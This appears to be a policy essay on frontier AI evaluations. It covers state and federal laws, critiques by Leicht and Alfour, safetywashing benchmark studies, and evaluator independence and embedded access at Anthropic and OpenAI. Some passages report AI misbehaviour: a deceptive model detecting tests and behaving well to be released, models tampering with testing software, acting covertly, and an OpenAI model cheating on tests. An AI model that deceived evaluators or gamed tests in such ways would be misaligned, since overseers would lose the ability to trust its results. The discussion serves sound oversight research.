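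Their bill would go further than the state laws on independent review. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), every very large developer would have to retain a federally licensed independent verifier to judge whether its mitigations reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. An auditor in Illinois only has to check whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework.

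President Trump was not persuaded for most of September. Axios reported that he had rejected AI guardrails because he thought the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president. But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. That same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so it does not meet the standard for the persuasion route, which requires a binding rule. It also followed a summer in which there were break-ins and the companies' own leaders made public appeals, either of which may have mattered more than evaluations.

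### Leicht's warning about alarming results

Anton Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, supports using evaluations in policy but thinks the politics around them could ruin them. He thinks they succeeded early on partly because they offend few people. They seem scientific and neutral, and they put little burden on the industry as long as the results have few consequences.

One of Leicht's worries is publicity. A test that shows a new model doing something frightening gets attention from journalists and on social media, and the headline is almost as good if the model does it in 1% of runs as in 50%. A company that wants investors to believe it is close to human-level AI can also use a finding that its model can plan and scheme. Developers decide which evaluators get access and which results to feature. Leicht expects politicians to conclude that evaluators are part of the companies'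 marketing, and to discount their findings. People who accused Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do already had a similar suspicion.

Leicht also points out that two people can read the same result in opposite ways. A typical finding is that a model did something dangerous under certain conditions. Worried readers notice the dangerous act, while sceptics notice that the evaluators arranged the conditions. The sceptics have a point because a general improvement in ability makes many dangerous acts possible, but so do the worried readers, because real users also give models strange instructions. If a legislator wanted to ban the release of any model that schemes, the two camps could not agree on whether a given model had schemed.

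The problem gets worse each time developers publish worrying results and then release the model as planned, because everyone gets used to doing nothing. Leicht argues that if the results show serious danger now, evaluators should demand that developers stop. He believes the results show only where the technology is heading, so he considers dramatic coverage of each model misleading and expects it to make later warnings less credible. He imagines a sceptic pointing out that evaluators worried about OpenAI's o1 model, but OpenAI released it anyway and no harm followed.

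Opponents can also criticise evaluators' ties to policy advocates. Many evaluators share funders with the policy groups that want governments to require evaluations, so opponents can accuse those groups of lobbying for their sister organisations' income. Leicht gives the example of Dan Hendrycks, who helped to draft SB 1047 while he was involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. Hendrycks resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks it may already have reduced political support for the bill.

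Events since then support only part of Leicht's account. The unanimous vote in the Illinois House seems inconsistent with the idea that years of alarming results had left legislators numb, and Anthropic did restrict Mythos Preview after its tests. The federal response fits his account better. He also observed that no jurisdiction required a model to achieve specific test results before release, and that is still true of the three states with frontier AI laws.

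Leicht suggests that every evaluation should lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from releasing the model without limits to not releasing it at all. The public could later check whether anyone had raised a false alarm. Evaluators have reasons to resist making such recommendations. The AI Security Institute considers the science too immature to certify a system as safe, and Beth Barnes says METR tries to be neutral and a little boring, and to explain rather than persuade. That restraint protects an evaluator's reputation, but it leaves somebody else to decide how to respond to a result.

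### Do ready-made testers make laws easier to pass?

Defenders of evaluations replied to the ControlAI adviser that evaluations can make it easier to pass laws restraining AI companies, even if no result has persuaded anyone. Such a law needs some means of enforcement, and if evaluators are already testing models voluntarily, it only has to make companies cooperate with them. One commenter compared this with the US Food and Drug Administration, which in 1962 gained the power to demand proof that drugs work. Public anger over a disaster created the political will, but earlier laws had laid the groundwork.

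The recent rules give this argument some support, because a shortage of auditors and evaluators weakened them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee put off its proposed audits until 2030 to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The EU Code excuses a company that cannot find a qualified evaluator. If competent evaluators were less scarce, legislators could set earlier dates and companies would need the exemption less often. Funders who pay to train evaluators may therefore affect what laws can require, even if politicians don't read the evaluators' findings.

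The commenter who drew the comparison with drug regulation also claimed that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting AI laws passed, but did not say how they had helped with any particular law. A country can also have a testing body for years without passing a law on frontier AI. Britain has had one of the best-staffed since 2023, yet the government's September 2026 update on AI policy listed no such bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was still calling for one.

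## Do evaluations replace mitigation and legitimise deployment?

The British government has tested AI models since 2023 without passing a law on frontier AI. Some people who worry about AI think testing itself encourages this kind of inaction. Their criticism contains four claims, which are easier to judge separately:

- Funders and developers test models instead of reducing the risk.
- A good test result gives a developer an excuse to release a model.
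- Testing leaves the public to prove that a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to prove that it is safe.
- Developers and researchers present gains in capability as progress on safety.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, a developer could add every safeguard that its tests show is needed and still advertise a meaningless score as evidence of safety.

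### The ControlAI adviser's argument

The first three claims appear together in the ControlAI adviser's essay on evaluations. Its author is almost certainly Gabriel Alfour, because the essay treats Alfour's *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) as its author's own article, and Clearer Thinking, a podcast, describes him as an adviser to ControlAI. A comment beneath the essay suggests that it dates from early 2026. Alfour's first argument has four premises:

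1. Evaluators reduce risk only if somebody forbids developers to build or release models with dangerous abilities.
2. No regulation does this.
3. No outside evaluation has ever forced a company to do anything.
4. Evaluations divert effort from campaigning for such regulation.

He concludes that the work is worth little until governments ban dangerous abilities. He wants no further investment in it and thinks stopping it altogether may be right.

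Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, had come close to stating the first premise in 2023, when it listed among its assumptions that regulation would require outside audits and action on worrying results. But the premise is too strong, because Anthropic added classifiers and security controls for Claude Opus 4 though no law required them.

Alfour quoted Apollo Research's two assumptions and replied that no such regulation existed. Commenters correctly pointed out that regulation did exist, citing laws in the European Union, California, New York, Texas and South Korea. But Alfour was mostly right that regulation didn't require developers to act on test results, since the American laws on frontier AI let developers decide in their own frameworks whether a result holds back a model.

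One of the commenters who thought existing evaluation work makes regulation easier to pass also considered having legislators create an agency with broad powers and let it settle the technical details later. The commenter thought this would take more political will and might produce a slow bureaucracy that achieved little.

Alfour offers little evidence for the last premise. In his view, most ordinary people and politicians have never heard that AI might cause human extinction, and somebody needs to tell them. He thinks evaluation appeals to employees and funders who care about extinction but would rather not discuss it in public. His Google searches for the word "extinction" found no results on the AI Security Institute's website, one on Apollo Research's and two on METR's. That supports his claim that evaluators avoid the subject, but it doesn't show that the same people would otherwise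 have campaigned for a ban.

*What’s the deal with evals* suggests two other reasons funders might favour this work. First, a funder can point to a finished test, whereas a grant for theory or policy may produce nothing visible. Second, AI companies welcome tests and will use them. The post presents this as speculation about funders' psychology. If it is right, evaluations could attract money for reasons unrelated to how much they reduce risk.

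### Has an outside evaluation held back a model?

Alfour also believed that no outside evaluation had ever blocked, delayed or restricted a model before release. Developers' own tests had already done so for Claude Opus 4. Since he wrote the essay, internal tests have also led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview and have reportedly led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

Outside tests have a much weaker record. They supported Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview but did not clearly cause it, and the AI Security Institute published its results on GPT-6 Astra only after OpenAI had limited access to the model's hacking abilities.

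METR's investigation inside Anthropic comes closest to a counterexample, because the company delayed training its next model within a month of METR's report. The timing suggests METR had some influence, but Amodei attributed the delay to Anthropic's own higher standards.

None of these cases refutes Alfour's claim about outside evaluations, though any private effects would be hard to see. Beth Barnes has said that METR did some of its early testing under confidentiality agreements, without formal permission to alert anyone to a concern. This makes it harder to know whether a company changed a model because of what METR found, and it also shows how little power METR had to insist on changes.

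### Does a good result license a release?

The main testing bodies, including the AI Security Institute, do not claim to certify models as safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that tests cannot give total confidence in a model's safety and that researchers do not claim they can. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* calls evaluations valuable but advises against relying on them as the main way to ensure safety.

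These disclaimers do not control what a developer does with a result. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that benchmark scores can become "de facto deployment justifications" while missing the failures that matter most in practice. This happens when people treat the result of a narrow test as evidence of general safety.

Developers can release a model without a pass, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-4 before the Alignment Research Center could test the final version. But a pass may make a release look more responsible than it is and weaken objections to it. One commenter on Alfour's essay thought evaluators should therefore be slow to tell officials that a model cannot yet cause a particular catastrophe. An official who relaxed on hearing this might later regret the conversation. The commenter preferred to share mainly information that makes people more willing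 to act. This would be a bad policy for an evaluator, because people would stop believing its warnings once they learned that it withheld reassuring results.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made a sharper criticism of Anthropic's alignment tests for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic ran the same tests on many versions of the model during training and used the results to guide further training. The blogger inferred that Anthropic had an unstated rule to keep training until a version passed enough tests, and then release it. Under such a rule, every released model will have passed enough tests, whether or not it is safe.

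Two kinds of bad model could pass the evaluations. One would detect that it was being tested and behave well so that it would be released. The other would have learned to behave well in the tested situations but would still behave badly in others. The blogger asked whether a company that had mistakenly cleared a deceptive model would have published anything different.

An example with invented numbers shows what this criticism depends on. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of producing a flawed model, and its test catches 90% of flawed models and never fails a sound one. If the company tests each model once, about 9% of those that pass are flawed. Now suppose it adjusts and retests each model that fails, up to a total of ten tests, but the adjustments never remove the flaw. If a flawed model's test results are independent of each other, it has a 65% chance of passing eventually, and about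 39% of the models that pass are flawed.

Suppose instead that each adjustment has an even chance of removing the flaw. Then only about 9% of the models that pass are flawed, and the company produces many more sound models than it would by testing once. Training in response to tests is therefore a good idea if it fixes the underlying problem, but it makes the pass misleading if it fixes only the behaviour the test measures. OpenAI and Apollo Research may have done some of both when they trained models not to act covertly.

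Two Anthropic researchers who had helped to write the assessment replied to nostalgebraist. One said that Anthropic did not train the model on material resembling a fixed set of alignment tests, and that its testers kept looking for new ways to provoke bad behaviour. The researcher conceded that much the same problem would eventually arise if a company trained a model until even its best testers could not provoke bad behaviour, but said Anthropic had not gone very far in this direction with Opus 4.

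The other researcher said the actual rule was to continue until the team was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. The team had not kept any tests completely separate until the end, though it relied less on tests that had strongly influenced training. It had also tested earlier versions, and a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some stage.

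Both researchers said that the assessment was not a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One was nervous about the findings and wanted readers to be able to decide whether they should be nervous too. This researcher first wrote, in a comment they later edited, that Opus 4 was released because it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried its hardest. On that account, evidence about capability did justify the release. The argument was reasonable for a weaker model, but it gets harder to make as models improve.

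*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents a broader objection in its counter-case, which is that tests of a model alone cannot justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm. The company might change the model after the test. The testing software might be faulty, or the model might interfere with it. Commercial pressure might lead the company to weaken its oversight. Other dangerous industries require safety staff to show they are competent, but AI safety has no such rules. Any one of these gaps could undermine a good test result. Dropping the tests would not close any of them, and closing them would take better oversight alongside the tests.

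### Who has to prove what?

Alfour's second argument is about the burden of proof. In 2023, leading experts warned that AI might cause human extinction. They still disagree widely about how likely this is, when the first systems with general intelligence will arrive, and how to make them safe. Alfour thinks that when experts know so little and still warn of extinction, companies should have to stop unless they can prove that their research will not kill everyone. He says that ordinary people and many policymakers find this obvious.

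In his view, evaluators reverse this principle, because they let companies continue until someone else shows that a particular model is dangerous. Charities and governments then fund the search for evidence, although the companies create the risk.

A commenter replied that in common-law systems the burden of proof already falls on the public, because selling an AI model is legal until someone persuades legislators to restrict it. This is a good answer to the claim that evaluators moved the burden, since before the tests began, developers had no general duty to prove their models safe. Alfour could still argue that evaluators help keep the burden on the public by making the current arrangement look adequate.

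The two views call for different tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites the researcher Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will need to prove models dangerous. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk sectors commonly do.

When a model starts to pass the easy tests, its developers lose their evidence that it is harmless. If they have to prove safety, they must then do something, but if the public has to prove danger, the result may have no effect until someone builds a much harder test. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for tests that could show that a risk exists was therefore especially useful if the public has to prove danger. The call may have been a realistic response to the law at the time, but it supports Alfour's view of what evaluators were preparing for.

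Capability tests can also support a rule that puts the burden of proof on developers. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, added protections because they could not rule out a danger. When Anthropic later raised its threshold for AI research, the new rule shifted part of that burden away from the company, and would have done so no matter how good the tests were.

### When a safety score measures capability

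Grey and Segerie use "safetywashing" more narrowly to mean capability improvements misrepresented as safety advances. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how easily this could happen by asking whether models did better on safety benchmarks simply because they were more capable.

Ren and colleagues collected results for 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation and gave each model a single capability score. They then ranked the models by that score and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical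 and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts; researchers use it to study the supervision of very capable AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | The model gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
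| Discrim-Eval | The model treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | The model resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | The model does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | The model lacks knowledge that could help with a biological weapon | −0.88 |

The general ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so by this measure ETHICS and TruthfulQA are hard to distinguish from tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to general capability. A company could raise its scores on those benchmarks just by training a larger model, and call the result progress on safety.

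One of their examples shows how a scoring formula can cause this. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where a lower score is better. If c is the model's confidence and p is how often it is right at that level of confidence, a common version of the score is

average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p).

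Only the first term measures calibration, and the second is small whenever the model is nearly always right. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is 80% confident but right 95% of the time gets a better score, 0.07, even though its confidence is 15 percentage points too low. Across language models, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based only on the first term.

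Ren and colleagues also found that companies sometimes ignore a benchmark's stated purpose. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose answers appear in the accompanying text. These questions mainly test reading and are meant for comparison with questions that have no clear answer, but Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety measure. Funders may similarly tempt researchers to describe ordinary capability work as safety research in grant applications.

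### What Ren's study means for dangerous-capability tests

The results for WMDP differ from the rest. WMDP tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone build a weapon or attack computers. Ren and colleagues reversed the scores, so that a model which knew more got a lower safety score. More capable models therefore looked less safe, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.88. A company can't use such a test to pass off a larger model as a safer one, and Ren and colleagues concluded that tests of this kind are generally not prone to safetywashing.

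*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the study, distinguishes benchmarks whose scores people try to raise from diagnostic tests, which show whether a model has reached a threshold. The researchers studied the first kind and acknowledged that the second is important. Their findings are therefore weak evidence against the tests that Open Philanthropy mainly funded.

The WMDP figures raise a different doubt. If a test of dangerous knowledge ranks models in almost the same order as their general ability, it adds little to what general benchmarks show about which model knows more. The test becomes more useful when a developer tries to remove the knowledge. If a very capable model scores far worse on WMDP than others like it, the removal has probably had some effect. Researchers can then use a capability test to guide mitigation, by trying several removal methods and keeping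 the best one.

Commenters on the post objected that newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety work, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. They also objected that choosing different models could change the correlation. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations were not evidence of cause and might not hold for later models. He offered them as a starting point for finding the safety problems that will persist as models improve. Identifying those problems is useful to a funder, who has little reason to pay for progress that companies will make anyway.

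In later studies, the relationship between capability and safety depended heavily on the test. *PropensityBench* (2025) reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their safety. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, found that more capable models were generally safer.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) showed that even the choice of metric can change the result. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of what AI agents did and picks out the unsafe ones. Scores correlated with general knowledge at 0.71 when the metric counted mistakes on both safe and unsafe records, but at 0.16 when it counted only how many safe records the model recognised. On the benchmark's usual metric, a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

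The AgentHarm benchmark has a different weakness. A model scores as safer when it completes less of a harmful task, so it may look safe because it is incompetent. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, but it recognised only 4% of the safe records on R-Judge as safe.

Wang and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with all such correlations. They found a marked trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge scores with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but almost no correlation with 18 models (0.02).

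By September 2026, companies had still not solved the problem with the bias test BBQ. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. It found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests, yet BBQ was often the only bias test companies reported for a new commercial model. Safety benchmarks said to measure the same thing often ranked models quite differently. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that only 38% of the benchmarks it reviewed had definitions or measures based on an established framework, regulation or social standard. A company can therefore choose the benchmark that makes its model look best, even if every score it publishes is accurate.

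### Are developers the main audience?

People also use "safety-washing" to describe developers' policies. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's 2025 announcement applied the word to companies' safety frameworks, which he called "roadmaps towards an unsurvivable future". He added that tests like Cybench and RE-Bench could not support any conclusion relevant to a decision.

The staff member who replied thought the quality of developers' frameworks mattered little to the call, because he did not see developers as the main audience. He defended the two benchmarks as useful but imperfect measures of hacking and machine-learning engineering. He said they provided some evidence about catastrophic risk and already informed scaling policies and other proposals for governing AI, but would need to be harder and more robust before anyone could rely on them.

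This reply does not fully answer the criticism. The announcement justified evaluations partly by their role in if-then commitments, and the staff member mentioned scaling policies as a use for the results. If those policies are weak, evaluations are less useful for one of their main purposes. Governments may be a better audience, but so far their laws mostly require companies to publish and follow frameworks that the companies write themselves.

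But the commenter was too dismissive of the tests. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview clearly depended on evidence about what the model could do, though that evidence came from harder tests than Cybench.

### How to tell a substitute from a complement

The claim that testing replaces mitigation is hard to check because the two have grown together. Models became more capable and public concern rose, and either could have led companies to do more testing and add more safeguards. A simple comparison of safeguards before and after testing began would therefore probably overstate how much testing improved them.

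It would be better to compare several dangers within one company. Suppose a company began testing for biological weapons risks, then for another danger two years later. If safeguards against each danger improved soon after testing for it began, and not before, the tests probably helped. But companies tend to test for the dangers that already worry them, so researchers would also need to know when the company first planned the safeguards.

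| Evidence to collect | If testing replaces mitigation | If testing supports mitigation | Known so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against each danger, before and after tests for it began | Little change, or slower improvement | Faster improvement soon afterwards | Anthropic began work on Opus 4's protections before it had tested the finished model |
| Staff and computing power for tests and for safeguards | Tests take them from safeguards | Both grow, or tests show where safeguards need more | Companies publish too little to compare |
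| Response to a worrying result | Another report or another test | A safeguard, a restriction or a delay | Both have happened |
| Response to a reassuring result | Work on safeguards slows | Work continues, or moves to a more serious danger | Little public evidence |

The best evidence so far, in the third row, is mixed. Tests led to restrictions on Mythos Preview, but Anthropic responded to uncertain results for Claude Opus 4.6 with a report on sabotage risk. A critic could reasonably call that report a substitute for mitigation.

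Reassuring results matter just as much, because a test that finds nothing can increase risk if developers become less careful. Companies rarely announce that they have cancelled a safeguard, so outsiders would need internal plans and budgets from before and after the test to find out. An outside reviewer with access to the company could collect these without publishing commercial details. Funders could do a similar check on their own grants by recording what each applicant would have worked on without funding for evaluations.

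## Are the evaluators independent enough to be believed?

An outside reviewer could find out whether testing slows a company's work on safeguards, but everyone else would have to take the reviewer's word for it. The same is true of most tests on unreleased models. Few readers can rerun them, so sceptics will accept the results only if they trust the source.

Distrust of an evaluator weakens both its alarms and its all-clears, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an honest evaluator would raise an alarm about 80% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. A legislator who thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous should raise her estimate to about 46% after an alarm from an evaluator she trusts. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluator would report danger whatever the test showed, she should raise it only to about 8%. A campaigner who starts at 50%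 should drop to about 17% after an all-clear from an evaluator he trusts, but only to about 38% if he thinks there is a 50% chance that the evaluator hides alarms to please the company.

Evaluators have to convince both people who doubt that AI is dangerous and people who fear that it is. The first group is wary of evaluators' ties to the AI safety movement and its funders, and the second is wary of their ties to AI developers.

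### Access, secrecy and payment

Alfour, the ControlAI adviser, raised the second complaint in the last of his three arguments against evaluations. Developers decide whether an evaluator gets access to a model, when, and under what confidentiality terms. He wrote that insiders had told him they could not criticise AI companies publicly without losing access. He did not name them, so nobody can check this. A commenter who disputed much of his essay still thought this argument was better than his others.

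METR has been frank about how little power it had. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that she would not describe anything METR had done so far as "actually providing meaningful oversight". *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, with the companies providing some non-public access and computing credits. METR wanted to correct the impression that it officially oversaw all the leading developers and would speak up if it saw anything alarming.

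METR's access has since improved. For a review of Anthropic's risk reporting in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer let METR test the developer's most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning. METR wrote the public report but needed the developers' approval to disclose non-public information.

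METR still depends on developers' cooperation. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with developers. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute both had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute is part of the UK government, but OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreement with it as voluntary.

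An evaluator that a developer pays has a reason to want the next contract. This is less of a problem for METR, which accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments, though it accepts free use of models. In August 2026 METR reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months. British taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute. Alfour objects to charitable and public funding too.

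### Shared staff and a funder with ties

Barnes previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team, and the institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. According to Alfour, two of Apollo Research's co-founders left for Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, and another employee went to Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who once headed AI safety at the institute's American counterpart, was on OpenAI's board by November 2026.

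Alfour's concern applies even if everyone is honest. Evaluators who share a culture with developers may overlook the same dangers. They may also want their assessments to look reasonable to friends at the companies, or hope to work there.

The main funder, Open Philanthropy, had its own ties to AI companies. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. It later provided early funding for Apollo Research, and in 2022 it recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, which then housed Barnes's project. In 2023 Karnofsky disclosed financial interests in Anthropic and OpenAI through his marriage to Anthropic's president, and he later joined Anthropic.

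One of the people who did most to develop the funder's case for evaluations therefore had a family interest in two companies that its grantees tested. His disclosure lets readers account for that interest but does not remove it. Alfour gave no example of these ties changing a grant or a test result.

### How much do the ties prove?

Commenters on Alfour's essay replied that expertise is scarce. Few people know how to draw out the abilities of an advanced model, and many of them learned at the companies that build such models. American financial regulators recruit from Wall Street for the same reason. Alfour had accepted that a few senior staff from industry can be useful, but said the whole picture looked bad. The comparison with financial regulators is also weak because a regulator staffed by former bankers can still compel a bank to hand over its records, whereas METR and Apollo Research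 can only ask AI companies for theirs.

A shortage of capable evaluators may not be the main obstacle. An Anthropic employee wrote that he knew of no third party able to do a strong audit, and cited METR's own disclaimer. METR, however, thought that developers' willingness to share access and information limited such work more than its own capacity or expertise did.

Commenters also wanted Alfour to judge evaluators by what they had done. He had mentioned that some people in the field once shared a house, and one commenter pointed out that this was nine years earlier. Alfour answered that weak evidence is still evidence, and that outsiders need it because organisations choose what to publish about their conduct. Another reader partly agreed with him and wanted some evaluators from outside the social circle around the AI companies.

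METR's public conduct counts in its favour. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, Barnes said she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and had left partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. METR has since reported that an OpenAI model cheated on its tests, and has helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. But if a confidentiality agreement leads an evaluator to soften a finding, outsiders may not be able to tell its report from one by an evaluator that found nothing. An evaluator's right to publish therefore seems to matter more than where its staff used to work.

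Complete separation would bring problems too. Bogen, in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, points out that people with no relationship to a company can criticise it freely, but may lack the technical access to verify its claims. She suggests that the field work out what would make a moderately independent assessment trustworthy.

### Two scales for outside assessments

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of evaluator access, which take into account access to the model, information about it and the time allowed.

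| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: they also see some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: they see all the internals and can fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

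The levels are meant to correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice. In 2023, AL3 would have given the Alignment Research Center the fine-tuning access it needed to reach a firmer judgement about GPT-4. Deeper access can also prevent false alarms by letting evaluators rerun tests and see more context.

Evaluators with access to a developer's model might leak commercial secrets or ways around the model's safeguards, and those who work with several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Supervising them also takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can largely manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site document rooms and a dedicated liaison.

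A high access level makes a test more accurate, but an evaluator with full access to a model could still need the company's permission to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. The paper's four AI Assurance Levels describe how much of an audit's conclusion depends on the company's word.

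At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors spend limited time on a particular system and rely heavily on what the company provides. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information and a broader look at the company's risks. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors would check continuously and could rule out any significant deception by the company.

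Brundage and colleagues also propose rules for auditors. Auditors would disclose financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. Staff would have to wait for a set period before moving between industry and auditing. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which already assess AI companies, so they know the practical difficulties but also stand to gain from demand for audits.

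Experts are scarce, and if many of the best candidates have recently left a developer, a strict waiting period would exclude them just when the field needs to grow quickly.

### Embedded evaluators

After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Negotiations were difficult. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open to compromise.

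On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving METR this access. Six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. METR is in the highest tier, which has similar publication rights and much deeper access.

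OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of such agreements differ a good deal between companies and between evaluators.

| Evaluator and developer | What it can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
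| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records of internal use, over four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected alignment tests and a handful of models, over six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |

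METR's work at OpenAI focuses on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thought this looked like contract work and noted that none of the four evaluators would check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He welcomed the assessments but said they fell well short of Altman's pledge.

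Not all evaluators claim to be fully independent. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI must approve the staff it sends. But Transluce accepts no payment, will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

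In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo Research can speak to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, but it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

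Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. In October OpenAI dismissed three researchers, and two of them told CNBC they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and disputed that it was discouraging such contact. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if the three did break the rules, that fear would make interviews less useful.

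Time is another constraint. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the researchers acknowledged the agents' lower reliability in their own report.

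Anthropic's evaluators also vary in independence, and METR is much more independent than Accenture. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already ran a joint business group, although evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it still has a reason to keep a partner happy.

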